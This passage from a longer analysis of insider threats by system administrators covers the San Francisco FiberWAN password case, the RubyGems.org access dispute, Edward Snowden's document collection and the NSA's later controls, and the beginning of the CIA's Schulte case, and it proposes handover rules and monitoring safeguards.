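Chilton voted to convict, but he told the San Francisco Chronicle that if the city had been on trial, "they would be guilty, too". He thought Childs could have avoided prison by offering to create an account for someone else and letting that person remove Childs's access. This would have answered the speakerphone objection, since nobody would have had to say a password aloud. Chilton also thought the police might have left the matter to Childs's employer if Childs had not driven to Nevada and withdrawn $10,000 in cash.

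### Why the law reached an employee

On appeal, Childs argued that section 502 was meant for hackers, who have no right to be on a system, whereas the city had given him full access. The judges noted that four of the section's offences include access to a computer as an element, while the offence of denying service does not mention access. They inferred that the legislature meant this offence to cover people who get in lawfully and then abuse their position. They also cited a 1999 amendment that narrowed the employee's defence to acts reasonably necessary for the job. Legislative committees had described the amendment as closing a loophole for "disaffected employees".

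Childs also argued that "without permission" was too vague to give him fair warning. The judges reasoned that someone who breaks through a technical barrier to enter a system plainly acts without permission, and so does someone who builds a barrier to keep the owner out. They also rejected his claim to a right of silence, because the city needed the codes to run its network, not to gather evidence against him.

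The judges accepted that not every misuse of an employer's computer is a crime. They relied on three facts together: Childs alone could administer the network, the city had removed him from that role, and he knew that his refusal would leave the network without an administrator. The decision gives much less guidance about an administrator who is still in the job, has a capable colleague with equal access, and refuses to read a password out to a manager.

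The judges could treat the city's ownership as obvious because nobody seriously disputed it, except Childs in his copyright application. In the RubyGems dispute, the parties disagreed about ownership too.

### A service and its code

Ruby programmers share code in packages called gems, which they download from the website RubyGems.org using two programs, RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central, an American non-profit that began by organising conferences, has helped pay for the website's hosting since the site started. Volunteers did most of the work of maintaining and running it, according to *The RubyGems.org takeover* (Brockmeier, 2025). One of the most prominent was André Arko, who had helped run the service for more than ten years. He had also founded Ruby Together, a group that paid maintainers and merged with Ruby Central in 2021.

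The website ran on Ruby Central's cloud account with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The code was on GitHub, a site where programmers store and edit code together, under an account that several maintainers controlled. Brockmeier concluded that Ruby Central had a reasonable claim to own the running service. He found no indication that the maintainers had ever agreed to give Ruby Central authority over the code of RubyGems and Bundler, and the merger agreement did not transfer control of those projects.

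In practice, nobody had separated the two. Richard Schneeman joined Ruby Central's open-source committee after the dispute began and reconstructed events from interviews and access logs. Schneeman (2026) explains in *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* that members of certain GitHub teams could install new versions of the website and use its administration panel, where they could change who owned a gem or reset another user's credentials. Ruby Central therefore had to change permissions on GitHub to remove somebody fully from the service. But Marty Haught, its director of open source, had no administrator rights there and had to ask a maintainer to do it.

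Ruby Central wanted to remove Arko and Samuel Giddins. Arko had resigned from a paid advisory role in June 2025 but remained one of the engineers on call to respond to faults. In August he announced a new tool that might eventually replace RubyGems and Bundler, and Giddins, Ruby Central's security engineer, left to work on it with him. Arko had also offered to provide on-call cover without pay in return for the website's access logs. Ruby Central considered this a threat to users' privacy, while Arko said he wanted only information about companies. Both men said they would continue to maintain the code.

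Some maintainers believed that Ruby Central acted under pressure from a sponsor, Shopify. Brockmeier reported this claim along with denials from Ruby Central and a former Shopify employee. One board member did write that Ruby Central faced a funding deadline. In *Our Stewardship*, Ruby Central insisted that its decisions did not depend on funding but admitted that it had moved fast without publishing its reasons or a timeline.

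### Ten days of contradictory changes

On September 10, 2025 (September 9 in the United States), the maintainer Hiroshi Shibata reduced Arko's and Giddins's GitHub rights at Haught's request. He also reduced the rights of a third maintainer, Martin Emde, explaining that he had not known why Arko gave Emde such access in 2023. The logs that Schneeman published show cuts for only these three, although another maintainer, Ellen Dash, wrote that everyone except Haught had been removed. Shibata restored all three maintainers' rights six days later. In the meantime, Emde had drafted rules for deciding who could hold or lose administrator rights.

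On a video call on September 17, four maintainers told Haught that no Ruby Central employee should keep administrator access to the GitHub account. They said that people earned it by contributing code and that existing administrators decided who deserved it. They suggested that Ruby Central make its own copy of whatever code it needed to run the website. Schneeman notes that Arko and Emde had both held this access while serving as Ruby Central's acting directors of open source, so they objected less to the organisation having control than to its taking control without their agreement.

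The next day the board decided to remove Arko and Giddins from the service and to suspend their ability to change the code. While making the change, Haught mistakenly removed four people from the GitHub account altogether. One of them was David Rodríguez, Bundler's most active contributor, whom Ruby Central wanted to keep. Eight minutes later Haught e-mailed Arko that his access to the live service had ended and that the on-call rotations were paused, and asked for a final invoice. The e-mail did not mention GitHub. Within the hour Haught wrote to all four, apologising for the GitHub removal, calling it temporary and promising to engage with Emde's proposal.

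That day, Haught also admitted in writing that Ruby Central had made a mistake by "conflating ownership of the code with ownership of the infra", according to Arko (2026), who published the message the following March.

### Eleven days without the root password

According to Ruby Central's *Rubygems.org AWS Root Access Event* (2025), the password for the AWS root account was in a shared vault that only Arko and two staff members could open. When Ruby Central withdrew Arko's access, staff deleted his personal AWS credentials but did not change the root password or replace the account's second login factor (such as a code from a phone).

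At 04:34 UTC on September 19, still the evening of the 18th in California, somebody logged in as root. Over the next three minutes that person changed the password and stripped authorised staff of some of their rights. Ruby Central didn't notice. On September 30 Arko e-mailed Haught to say that he still had access to the live service through the root account, and seven minutes later a blogger published screenshots of that access. When staff tried the root password in their vault, it no longer worked, and they reset it within four minutes.

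Ruby Central described the September 19 changes as an unsuccessful attempt to lock out authorised staff. In *The RubyGems "security incident"*, Arko (2025) replied that he had locked down the root account to protect it. He wrote that he was the primary engineer on call and that the sudden removals made no sense alongside Haught's apologies, so he feared that somebody had hacked an account or was impersonating staff. The two sides largely agree about what happened to the root account but disagree about whether Arko still had the authority to make the changes.

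Some evidence supports Arko's explanation. Haught had sent contradictory messages, and a sudden loss of permissions across a team can indicate an attack. Arko also left the account's recovery e-mail address under Ruby Central's control, which let staff regain access quickly. Somebody determined to keep the account would probably have changed that address first.

The timing and his silence count against him. Haught had e-mailed him more than ten hours earlier to say that he was off the service. If he suspected that the e-mail was fake, he could have checked with a board member. An engineer who locks an account against intruders would also normally tell its owner at once. According to Ruby Central, he first disclosed his access on September 30. His e-mail that day, which he has published in full, describes "uninterrupted access" but doesn't mention the new password or the rights his colleagues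 had lost. He says he realised within a couple of days of September 19 that the removals were deliberate.

They also disagree about Arko's access to the shared passwords. Ruby Central said that it had removed Arko from its password manager and had not considered that he might have a copy of the password elsewhere. Arko replied that it had removed him from the wrong one, because the operators kept their passwords in a separate "RubyGems" vault that he could still open on October 9. According to its timeline, Ruby Central revoked all the associated accounts and old credentials on September 30, but Arko told Haught on October 5 that other shared credentials still worked.

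Nobody has shown that Arko took or damaged anything. Ruby Central found no evidence of harm to users' data, accounts or gems. In *Towards an Amicable Resolution with Ruby Central* (2026), Arko counts three audits that reached this result and hopes they settle the matter. But Ruby Central's board called the independent audit inconclusive in March 2026 because key logs were no longer available. The audits therefore only partly support Arko, though they give Ruby Central no grounds for accusing him of theft.

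### Who has RubyGems now

On October 17, 2025, the team that develops the Ruby language, led by its creator Yukihiro Matsumoto, took over the code of RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central kept the website and agreed to share management of the code. This gave the code an owner whom both sides respected, though nobody had consulted the removed maintainers. Nine days later, in Arko (2025), *We want to move Ruby forward*, six of them offered to transfer their own claims, including those to the Bundler name and logo, to Matsumoto once they had a legal settlement with Ruby Central.

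In *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, Arko (2026) wrote that the settlement had not been reached by July 30, 2026. He said that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue him, that its lawyer had reported him to the FBI in March, and that talks had stalled over an agreement that would stop him, but not the organisation, from criticising the other side. This is one party's account of private negotiations. He also wrote that six of the seven people who had operated the website were gone. Ruby Central had the better claim to the service, but it lost most of the people who knew how to run it because of the way it exercised that claim.

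Ruby Central has since expanded its on-call team to six engineers and introduced written agreements for operators. In September 2025, it had no such agreements with some of the people who held access, and it had no written procedure for removing anyone.

### Writing the handover rule

A written rule for handing over access should list the owner of each part of the system separately. "RubyGems" covered a website, a cloud account, the code of two programs and a brand name, and different people had good claims to different parts. The rule should also specify who may order a handover, who receives the access, how the handover takes place and where an administrator can object. The table gives possible entries for the two cases.

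| | FiberWAN | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The city | Ruby Central for the website and cloud account; a separately named body for the code |
| Who may order a handover | The department's chief operating officer, confirmed by the city's chief information officer | Ruby Central's executive director, confirmed by a board officer; for the code, a vote under rules the maintainers have accepted |
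| Who receives access | Ybanez, or another engineer named in advance | Two operators named in advance |
| How | A new account in the recipient's name, tested before the old one closes | The same, followed by a new root password and second login factor |
| Where to object | A named official outside the department, who must answer within a day | A mediator whom both sides chose before any dispute |

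The person giving the order and the person receiving access should normally be different. This deals with Childs's complaint about unqualified managers without letting him choose his own successor. Requiring a second official to confirm the order also protects the administrator, who can check that the order is real by calling that official on a number already on file. Arko could then have quickly checked whether Haught's e-mail was genuine, and would have had little excuse for not doing so.

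The order should be in writing. Schneeman recommends telling people which access has changed, why, whether the change is permanent and whom they can ask about it. Haught's e-mail to Arko gave a brief reason but left out the GitHub changes, which affected Arko most. Childs testified that he gave the passwords to the mayor because the dispute had become public and he wanted to be able to prove that he had handed them over. A signed receipt would have given him that proof on July 9.

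Providing a way to object is harder. Childs had complained by phone to the city's chief information officer in June, but he had no formal way to challenge the handover. The RubyGems maintainers faced a board whose members they did not elect and which, according to Ruby Central's *Source of Truth Update* (2025), has never published its minutes. Administrators need to be able to appeal to someone who did not give the order. But the system needs a working administrator while the appeal is pending, so the rule should usually require the administrator to hand over the passwords before appealing. An order to do something that may be unlawful, such as opening private records, needs different treatment, because the harm may be done before anyone hears the appeal.

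Handing over access first also favours whoever gives the order, which is unfair when the dispute is about who owns the system. The RubyGems maintainers would have surrendered the code to the organisation whose claim they disputed. A neutral party should hold access until such a dispute is resolved. Matsumoto's team might have done this in September if the two sides had agreed to it beforehand.

The rule needs a separate provision for emergencies. An on-call engineer who suspects an intruder may have to change a root password at night. The rule can allow this if the engineer immediately phones two named people and puts the new password where the owner can reach it. An engineer who does both is defending the system, even if there was no intruder.

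A written rule on who could demand the passwords would not have forced Childs to tell the truth about them, but it would have given him a clear instruction to obey or disobey and left the jury with much less to infer. Such a rule has to exist before a dispute starts. Emde proposed his rules four days after Shibata first cut his access, and by then each side had reason to read every clause as directed against it.

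## Limiting what one administrator can read and copy: Edward Snowden and the NSA's repairs

Edward Snowden copied the NSA's files for months without taking control of any of its systems. The agency's managers could have closed his accounts in minutes, but they didn't know they had a reason to. A second administrator and a clear rule about passwords, which would have helped San Francisco, would have made no difference here because Snowden was allowed on the network and copying files was part of his job.

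The most detailed official account is the *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) by the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees American intelligence agencies. The committee's staff spent two years on it, and the government released it with many passages blacked out. The review is hostile to Snowden and partly second-hand, which weakens its claims about his character more than its account of how he collected the files.

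### A job that consisted of moving files

Snowden arrived in Hawaii at the end of March 2012 as a systems administrator employed by Dell, an NSA contractor. He had done similar work for the company for about three years. His job included moving large numbers of files between the agency's SharePoint servers, which run a Microsoft product for storing and sharing documents.

Officials told NPR (2013) that Snowden's job included moving especially sensitive documents from shared pages on the NSA's internal website to a more secure location. The agency had noticed that too many people could read some of its secrets, and the task let Snowden read the documents as he moved them. NPR called the assignment perfect cover for a leaker. One official said that people saw him moving documents, but that this was his job.

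Snowden was one of many people with this kind of access. General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors (The Washington Times, 2013).

### How he gathered the files

The House committee dates the start of Snowden's mass downloading to July 12, 2012, and found that none of his methods needed advanced computer skills. He began with two ordinary bulk-download programs that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. He gave the programs lists of page addresses, sometimes writing a short script to generate them, and the programs copied everything on those pages, whatever its subject.

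Next he used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal network drives, the space on a shared server where each person keeps their own work. Some of these drives belonged to people who were deciding whether to hire him for another job, and he searched them for files about hiring and promotion. The documents he had taken included the NSA's test for applicants to its hacking division, with the answers. He passed the test but turned down the job over the salary.

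According to the committee, he also asked several colleagues for their security credentials so that he could open information he couldn't reach with his own. MPR News' *NSA: Snowden didn't act alone* describes a February 2014 memo from the NSA to Congress about one such case. A civilian employee had told the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, an encrypted key that identifies its holder to the network. The NSA alleged that Snowden also captured the certificate's password when the employee typed it in. The employee lost his security clearance and resigned. Borrowed credentials, like shared passwords, also make an audit log misleading about who did what.

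Snowden denied this part of the story in an online question-and-answer session in January 2014, quoted by MPR News. He wrote that he had stolen no passwords and had not tricked "an army of co-workers". The NSA's memo described only one captured password, but the two accounts still conflict about it, and no court has tested either.

### Why the volume raised no alert

Software that looks for abnormal network traffic needs a baseline of normal traffic. Snowden's job involved transferring huge amounts of data, so the NSA's systems raised no alert when he did the same for himself. The committee noted that he was authorised to move large quantities of data around the network but not to collect it for removal. A traffic monitor can't detect that difference because it depends on what he intended.

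It could, however, have checked where the files went. A transfer between two servers has a source and a destination, and Snowden was saving copies to a third place, his own network drive. In 2012 a fellow administrator noticed that this drive held far more than most people's and asked him what he was doing. The government has blacked out part of Snowden's answer, but he described a task for the NSA's networks that was consistent with his job. The committee doesn't record any further action by the colleague.

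The colleague had spotted what the automatic alerts missed and asked the right question, but he asked Snowden, who had a reason to lie. He could have checked the answer with Snowden's supervisor or against a record of assigned work, if one existed. Understandably, he didn't, since an administrator with an overfull drive is nearly always in the middle of a backup or a migration, and checking up on a colleague feels like an accusation.

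The NSA's logs were another possible safeguard. Its networks recorded everything a user did on an ordinary desktop computer connected to them. But in August 2012 Snowden asked for a hybrid workstation, a physical computer that displayed a desktop running on a distant server. These were common at NSA Hawaii at the time. The committee concluded that this setup opened a loophole, which the NSA apparently didn't know about, but most of the explanation is still secret.

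When Snowden changed jobs in the spring of 2013, his new desk had no such machine, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old building after hours to take documents out. His new job gave him no reason to be there, and comparing the door records with staff assignments might have exposed him.

The House committee believed that three fairly simple measures would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took: automatically detecting bulk-download tools, disabling drives and ports on computers whose users didn't need them, and requiring a second person for every transfer to removable media such as USB sticks. The first is the least convincing, since administrators had legitimate uses for those tools. The last looks strongest because it applies when files leave the network, however they were collected.

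### What his administrator rights added

People without administrator rights could read many of the documents that made Snowden famous. Officials told NPR that the leaked presentations, reports and court orders had all been in a file-sharing area of the NSA's internal website, open to anyone with the right top-secret clearance. Alexander told Congress that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the agencies had moved from "need-to-know" to "need-to-share" so that analysts could connect information held in different places. The shared pages described how the NSA worked, and were much less tightly controlled than its databases of intercepted communications and telephone records.

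The officials were talking about what newspapers had published by September 2013, while the House committee was describing everything Snowden copied, including the contents of private drives. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that his administrator rights mattered more to how much he copied than to what newspapers first reported.

Snowden's manager at Booz Allen Hamilton, the contractor he joined in the spring of 2013, later tried to distinguish his access as an administrator from his access as an analyst. As an administrator, the manager wrote in The Cipher Brief, Snowden could potentially get into workstations, servers, shared drives and the inner workings of some databases, but not into raw signals intelligence (the intercepted communications themselves). He first gained access to that as an analyst in April 2013, about a month and a half before he left for Hong Kong.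 He twice asked the manager how to get data from PRISM, the surveillance programme that featured in the early leaks. The team in Hawaii was not authorised to have that data, and the manager thought the requests unremarkable.

| Source of access | What it opened | What could have narrowed it |
|---|---|---|
| A top-secret clearance, like that of thousands of others | Documents on shared internal pages | Limiting each document to people who need it |
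| Administrator rights | Colleagues' drives, servers, parts of some databases | Storage that administrators can move but not open |
| Colleagues' credentials | Files those colleagues could read and he could not | Login keys that cannot leave their owner |
| The analyst job, from April 2013 | Raw intercepts and more documents | Review of searches, which the NSA already had |

The NSA supervised access to its intercepts most closely. Two auditors checked every search that an analyst made in the signals intelligence system. They would not have caught Snowden, his former manager wrote, because he seems to have taken presentations, drafts and finished reports from outside that system. These documents described how the NSA collected the intercepts.

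The manager also thought it extremely dangerous for one person to be both an analyst and an administrator. Snowden left the technology directorate on a Friday and started as an analyst the following Monday, and his manager didn't know whether anyone had cancelled all his old access rights.

### How far to trust the House committee

To avoid interfering with a prosecution, the committee did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department considered a possible witness at his trial. Instead of interviewing his co-workers and supervisors, its staff spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with them, so a remark by a colleague in Hawaii passed through at least two other people before it reached the committee.

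The account of the downloading rests mainly on the NSA's technical reconstruction, which is better evidence than people's recollections of Snowden, though it comes from the agency he embarrassed. The committee put the total at 1.5 million documents, excluding 374,000 blank ones, but in February 2014 senior officials acknowledged that they didn't know how many files he had taken. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned fewer than 1,500 documents, less than 0.1 percent of the committee's total.

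According to The Intercept, Snowden responded that the review was full of "obvious falsehoods" and cited the journalist Barton Gellman, who had also criticised it. Two of The Intercept's founders had received documents from Snowden, so it has a stake in the argument. But the committee's own footnotes support some of the criticism. The committee stated flatly in its summary that Snowden never obtained the equivalent of a high-school diploma, but noted in a footnote that an associate claimed to have seen official records that he received one in 2004.

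Snowden and the committee also disagree about his motives. Snowden has called the March 2013 testimony of James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, his breaking point. The committee replied that he had begun downloading eight months earlier, shortly after a manager reprimanded him over an angry e-mail. Those dates are hard to reconcile with Snowden's account, but he might have collected documents before deciding to publish them, and the timing doesn't prove that he acted out of resentment.

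These disputes have little bearing on the NSA's controls, because a foreign spy, a disgruntled technician or a sincere objector could have copied the same files by the same methods.

### Whether he was a whistleblower

The committee argued that Snowden was not a whistleblower, because under American law a whistleblower takes evidence of wrongdoing to an authorised recipient, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and Snowden went to the press. He has claimed that he reported concerns to more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this. It did find an e-mail from April 2013 in which he asked the NSA's lawyers whether a training course was right to rank executive orders equally with statutes. A lawyer replied within days that an executive order can't override a statute, and Snowden didn't write back. He already knew how to use official channels,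 having complained to the CIA's inspector general about his supervisors as a new employee there in 2006. He received an answer the next day and then dropped the matter.

Snowden's supporters call him a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, someone who exposes wrongdoing the public ought to know about. Their best evidence came in 2015, when a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the first story from his leak had revealed, went beyond what Congress had authorised. Snowden has argued that as a contractor he had no protection from retaliation. He has said he would return to the United States if he could have a fair trial and argue that he acted in the public interest, a defence that the Espionage Act doesn't permit.

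The committee's case that Snowden was protected from reprisals is weaker than its summary suggests. It conceded that the 1998 law on intelligence whistleblowers, which covers contractors, does not explicitly forbid reprisals. It relied instead on a Defense Department regulation and a statute protecting contractors who reported violations of law related to a contract. But it also observed that Snowden objected to the programmes on policy and constitutional grounds, which that statute did not clearly cover. From July 2013, the statute excluded intelligence contractors.

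The committee's failure to find complaints is also weaker evidence because its staff did not question the people Snowden worked with, who might have heard concerns he never put in writing.

If the committee is right, the NSA had adequate channels and needed to make sure that staff knew about and trusted them, which would have taken some work. When Snowden copied a senior executive into an argument about a faulty software update in June 2012, the official managing his contract told him that "under no circumstances" could a contractor point fingers at a government manager. Another manager said more mildly that he had gone too far up the hierarchy. Neither was discussing surveillance, but a contractor could easily have concluded that taking any complaint to senior officials was unwelcome.

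If Snowden is right, publicising the reporting channels better would not be enough. An employee who objects to a secret programme that the agency's lawyers have approved would also need someone outside the agency with the authority to decide whether the lawyers were wrong, and protection from retaliation that even a contractor can enforce.

The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2024) covers six completed investigations of alleged reprisals, two of which confirmed retaliation. In one of those two, a senior employee caused a contractor's removal from a contract after the contractor made protected disclosures. These cases give some support to each side, since the reprisals were real and an official channel identified them. In 2022 the same office opened its first investigations branch outside the Washington area, at NSA Hawaii.

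### Forty repairs, 34 reported complete

In September 2013 the NSA's chief technology officer, Lonny Anderson, told NPR that the agency had restricted the use of USB sticks to areas under two-person control and would start tagging sensitive documents so that only people who needed them could open them. He said that if you have privileged access, "you're not going to do anything alone". Asked whether someone could now do what Snowden had done, he answered no.

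The wider programme, Secure the Net, began in June 2013 and grew to 40 initiatives to tighten controls on computers and data and increase oversight of staff. The NSA's director wanted them all finished by June 2015. That month the agency told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

Congress asked for an outside check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General sent auditors in 2016. They chose seven privileged-access initiatives that they thought presented the highest risk. They visited NSA sites in Washington, Texas and Utah and a laboratory at North Carolina State University, but not Hawaii. Because they did not choose the initiatives or sites at random, we can't use their results to estimate a failure rate for the whole programme.

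| Initiative | Auditors' verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new system of administrator levels | Effective | The levels existed, with a policy defining each |
| Count administrators and remove access they didn't need | Effective | The NSA had sorted them into three tiers |
| Require two people in data centres and machine rooms | Partial | Unlocked equipment, no guidance on keys |
| Require a second login step for administrators | Partial | Some high-risk administrators left out |
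| Monitor what privileged users do | Not effective | Technology not fully in place |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective | No reliable starting figure, then steady growth |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to transfer data on removable media | Not effective | The same |

The two-person initiative worked for controlling entry to the data centres but failed inside them. The auditors found that the centres followed consistent procedures for authorising people to enter, but when they tried the server racks, the cabinets that hold the machines, they found unlocked ones in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. A person who gets into a rack can attach a device or remove a disk. The NSA had no guidance on how managers should look after the keys.

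The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users went wrong at the start. Before the initiative, the agency did not know how many it had. Officials had used a manually kept spreadsheet, which they no longer had by the time of the audit. In the summer of 2013 they removed privileged access from a group of users, whom a senior official said they had picked arbitrarily, and made them reapply with a justification. This gave the agency its first usable count. Officials compared that count with the earlier, unsupported number and reported a reduction, rather than using it as a baseline for reductions. The number of privileged users then rose continuously.

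Much the same happened with data transfer agents, the people authorised to move files on removable media. The NSA's manually kept list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In January 2014 the agency told everyone who wanted this authority to apply for it. Officials concluded that the number of applications was lower than their old estimate and declared the initiative complete in March. Over the next year the number of approved agents rose.

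Making people reapply was still worthwhile because it forced the agency to look at each person's reasons and gave it a list it could check. But nobody could show that the agency had met its goal of having fewer people who could take files out.

The failure in monitoring is probably the most relevant to Snowden's case, though the government has blacked out most of the details. Three years after the leaks, the NSA still lacked the technology to monitor all its privileged users. It also had not finished introducing a second login step, which usually requires something like a physical token. That step could have made a colleague's captured password useless without the token, but it would not have stopped Snowden from using his own account.

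The published version of the audit gives completion dates for four of the seven initiatives. The NSA had declared all four complete, but the auditors agreed about only two. They found that officials had sometimes announced an initiative's completion before writing the internal report on it. The NSA's deputy chief information officer told them that the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. The agency finished a formal risk assessment in April 2016.

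The NSA accepted all the recommendations but disputed the tone. It asked the auditors to describe its approach as tactical or urgent, and called its progress "a good news story". It had a point about urgency, since in June 2013 nobody knew whether another administrator was doing the same thing, and waiting for a perfect plan would have been foolish. But by 2015 the agency had had two years to check what its emergency measures had achieved.

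The audit was secret until a freedom-of-information request led to the release of a redacted version in 2017. Government Executive's news article on the release, *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*, counted the two effective and two partial initiatives together as four that the NSA "had implemented". The article did mention the unlocked racks and the incomplete login checks, but a reader who remembered only the count would have thought that twice as many initiatives were effective.

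### The two-person rule after 2016

The NSA's inspector general continued to find problems with two-person access. Reporting to Congress on October 2018 to March 2019, the office said the agency had not properly implemented it in data centres and equipment rooms, according to ClearanceJobs' *NSA's Insider Threat Program Shows Shortcomings* (2019). *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) notes the same shortcoming in a later report. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) repeats the finding in nearly identical words for the six months to September 2022, nine years after Anderson's assurances.

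The repeated wording doesn't show how many rooms failed or whether the number was falling, but the findings of individual inspections were a little more specific. In 2022 inspectors found unsecured equipment racks at the NSA's office serving two military commands, and poor data-centre security at another office.

The inspector general's public reports for March 2024 and September 2025 don't mention two-person access, and they list old recommendations only by date and number, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has fixed the problem. One recommendation still open in March 2024 was dated June 19, 2015, the date of an internal audit of server security that the Defense Department's auditors had cited. The recommendation was no longer on the list in September 2025. If it came from that audit, as seems likely, the NSA took more than eight years to deal with it.

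The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) says that an outside accounting firm made 13 findings about the agency's information security. The firm concluded that, as of May 31, 2025, the programme did not meet the federal definition of effective, which requires a score of at least four out of five. It attributed the findings to managers who did not consistently enforce the agency's own policies.

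Even perfect control of the machine rooms would have done little to stop Snowden, who worked at a desk. Anderson had made the more ambitious promise that privileged users would not act alone on the network, and the House committee had directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators. The public audits contain much less information about whether that happened. In a more relevant finding from 2022, the inspector general reported that a table of data the NSA uses to manage access to information needed better separation of duties in key roles. As with Ruth's permission table, anyone who can change such data without a check may be able to widen their own access.

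### Running storage without reading it

Snowden's job required him to move documents, but not to read them. An organisation can let its storage administrators handle files without reading them by encrypting the files before they reach the server. A separate team runs a service that holds the decryption keys and releases a key only to people entitled to read the file. The storage administrators can still copy, back up, restore and delete the encrypted files. They can also check that a copy is accurate by comparing checksums, which are short values computed from a file's contents that change if the contents do.

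Suppose an administrator has to move 200,000 documents to a new server. A work order names the old server, the new one and the number of files. The administrator copies the files in encrypted form, and someone from another team compares the count and checksums at both ends. The system sends its log of the copying to a machine the administrator doesn't run. If 30,000 files have also gone to a personal drive, the log shows a destination that isn't in the work order, so the reviewer can spot the problem without judging whether the volume is suspicious or the administrator seems trustworthy.

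Encryption has drawbacks. A server can't easily search, index or virus-scan documents it can't read, so some machines will need access to the readable text, and the people who run them need close supervision. The team that holds the keys becomes a new group of privileged users. It must not also run the storage, or one person could again both copy the documents and read them. It also needs a way to recover lost keys, because without them the documents would be lost too. San Francisco's routers had much the same weakness when only Childs had a copy of their configurations.

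Encryption also doesn't protect documents from people who are entitled to open them. The remedy for the NSA's shared pages was to restrict each document to the people who needed it, which is what Anderson meant by tagging. That makes it harder for analysts to find unexpected connections, which is the problem the agencies were trying to solve after 2001. A compromise is to let many people read the pages but limit how many each person can copy in a day without giving a reason.

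Such a limit works only if each administrator has one account for maintenance, which cannot open documents, and an ordinary account for reading them. A maintenance account might handle a million files in a week without causing concern, but an ordinary account that opened ten thousand pages overnight would look strange whoever owned it. Snowden's downloading blended into his work partly because the NSA judged both by the same standard of normal activity.

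Before an organisation adopts these measures, it should decide what would count as success and record the starting figures somewhere safer than a hand-kept spreadsheet. It should then ask someone who does not report to the technology department to try to defeat the measures. The tester gets a normal administrator account and first tries to open dummy files placed on a colleague's drive. Next, the tester copies several thousand dummy files to a personal drive during a genuine migration, and the organisation times how long it takes for somebody to ask about it. When somebody does, the tester gives a plausible excuse to see whether anyone checks it.

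The people who make a repair shouldn't be the ones who decide whether it is complete. In 2022 the NSA said it had introduced controls on removable media, and its inspector general kept the recommendation open while testing them.

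## Removing an administrator's rights and protecting the records: the CIA and Ubiquiti cases

The CIA tried to remove Joshua Schulte's access, which the NSA never did with Snowden because nobody there suspected him. Schulte was a software developer who helped run part of one of the CIA's internal networks. In April 2016 his managers caught him restoring a right they had taken away, and they withdrew his administrator rights over a weekend. Prosecutors said he regained them for about 75 minutes the following Wednesday and copied the agency's archive of hacking tools. In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the wireless equipment maker Ubiquiti, stole his employer's data and changed the rules for keeping the logs that could expose him.

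Most of the detail about Schulte comes from the closing arguments in the transcript of his second trial, *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2022). The judge reminded jurors that closing arguments are not evidence. The two sides read the same records very differently, and the jury believed the prosecution. A judge later called the evidence "more than sufficient", as Weld reported in *Ex-CIA Coder's Conviction Mostly Upheld In WikiLeaks Case* (2023).

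### A computer inside a computer

Schulte joined the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence in 2012 and wrote hacking tools there. He worked on DevLAN, a classified network with about 200 users and no connection to the internet. The developers kept their notes on an internal website called Confluence, and he was one of its administrators.

Confluence ran on a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as software on a physical computer, called the host. The two have separate logins, so an administrator of the host can't necessarily open the files inside the virtual machine. But that administrator can save a snapshot of the virtual machine's complete state and later return the machine to that state. Confluence sent backups to a folder elsewhere on the network. Patrick Leedom, the prosecution's computer expert, testified that the only way into that folder was from inside the Confluence virtual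 machine.

At the end of March 2016, managers moved Schulte to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. On April 14 he found he had lost his administrator rights over his old branch's code library. He could still read and use the code, but other developers would have to review his changes. According to prosecutors, his former colleague Jeremy Weber refused three times to restore the rights, and a senior manager, Anthony Leonis, refused once. Minutes later Schulte used his wider rights over the whole suite of programs to restore them himself.

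Schulte told the jury that he had done this openly and that the written warning he received was minor. His managers were right to act quickly, even though the library was a small matter, because he had just overridden a refusal and could have overridden most others on the same programs. He had also told CIA security staff on April 8 that managers could remove his permissions but he would still have "full permission to everything".

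### What the weekend revocation missed

On Saturday, April 16, Weber and two technicians from the branch that ran the network removed the developers' administrator rights. They took a snapshot of Confluence first, in case something broke. The prosecution described which of Schulte's access routes they closed.

| Route | What the CIA did on April 16 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights on Confluence and related programs | Removed them | The old rights, inside the snapshot |
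| Passwords and keys for the Confluence machine | Changed them | The old ones, inside the snapshot |
| Password for the host | Changed it | Nothing |
| Schulte's digital key for the host | Left it in place | A working login |
| A session he had opened on the host on April 15 | Left it open | Administrator access without logging in again |
| The right to restore a snapshot | Left it in place | Control over which version of Confluence was running |

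The technicians worked carefully on Confluence itself, and Weber, who was losing his own rights, checked that his old logins had stopped working. But they treated the host as if its password were the only way in. A user with an open session doesn't normally have to enter the password again, and a user with a key can log in without it.

On Monday the CIA told Schulte about the change and asked him to confirm that he had no administrator access left. Within a few minutes he tried three of his old logins. Two failed, but his key to the host worked. He then reported that all his private keys with access had been destroyed or revoked. Like the colleague who asked Snowden about his overfull drive, the agency had asked the person with the most reason to give a false answer. Checking the host's list of accepted keys would have been more reliable.

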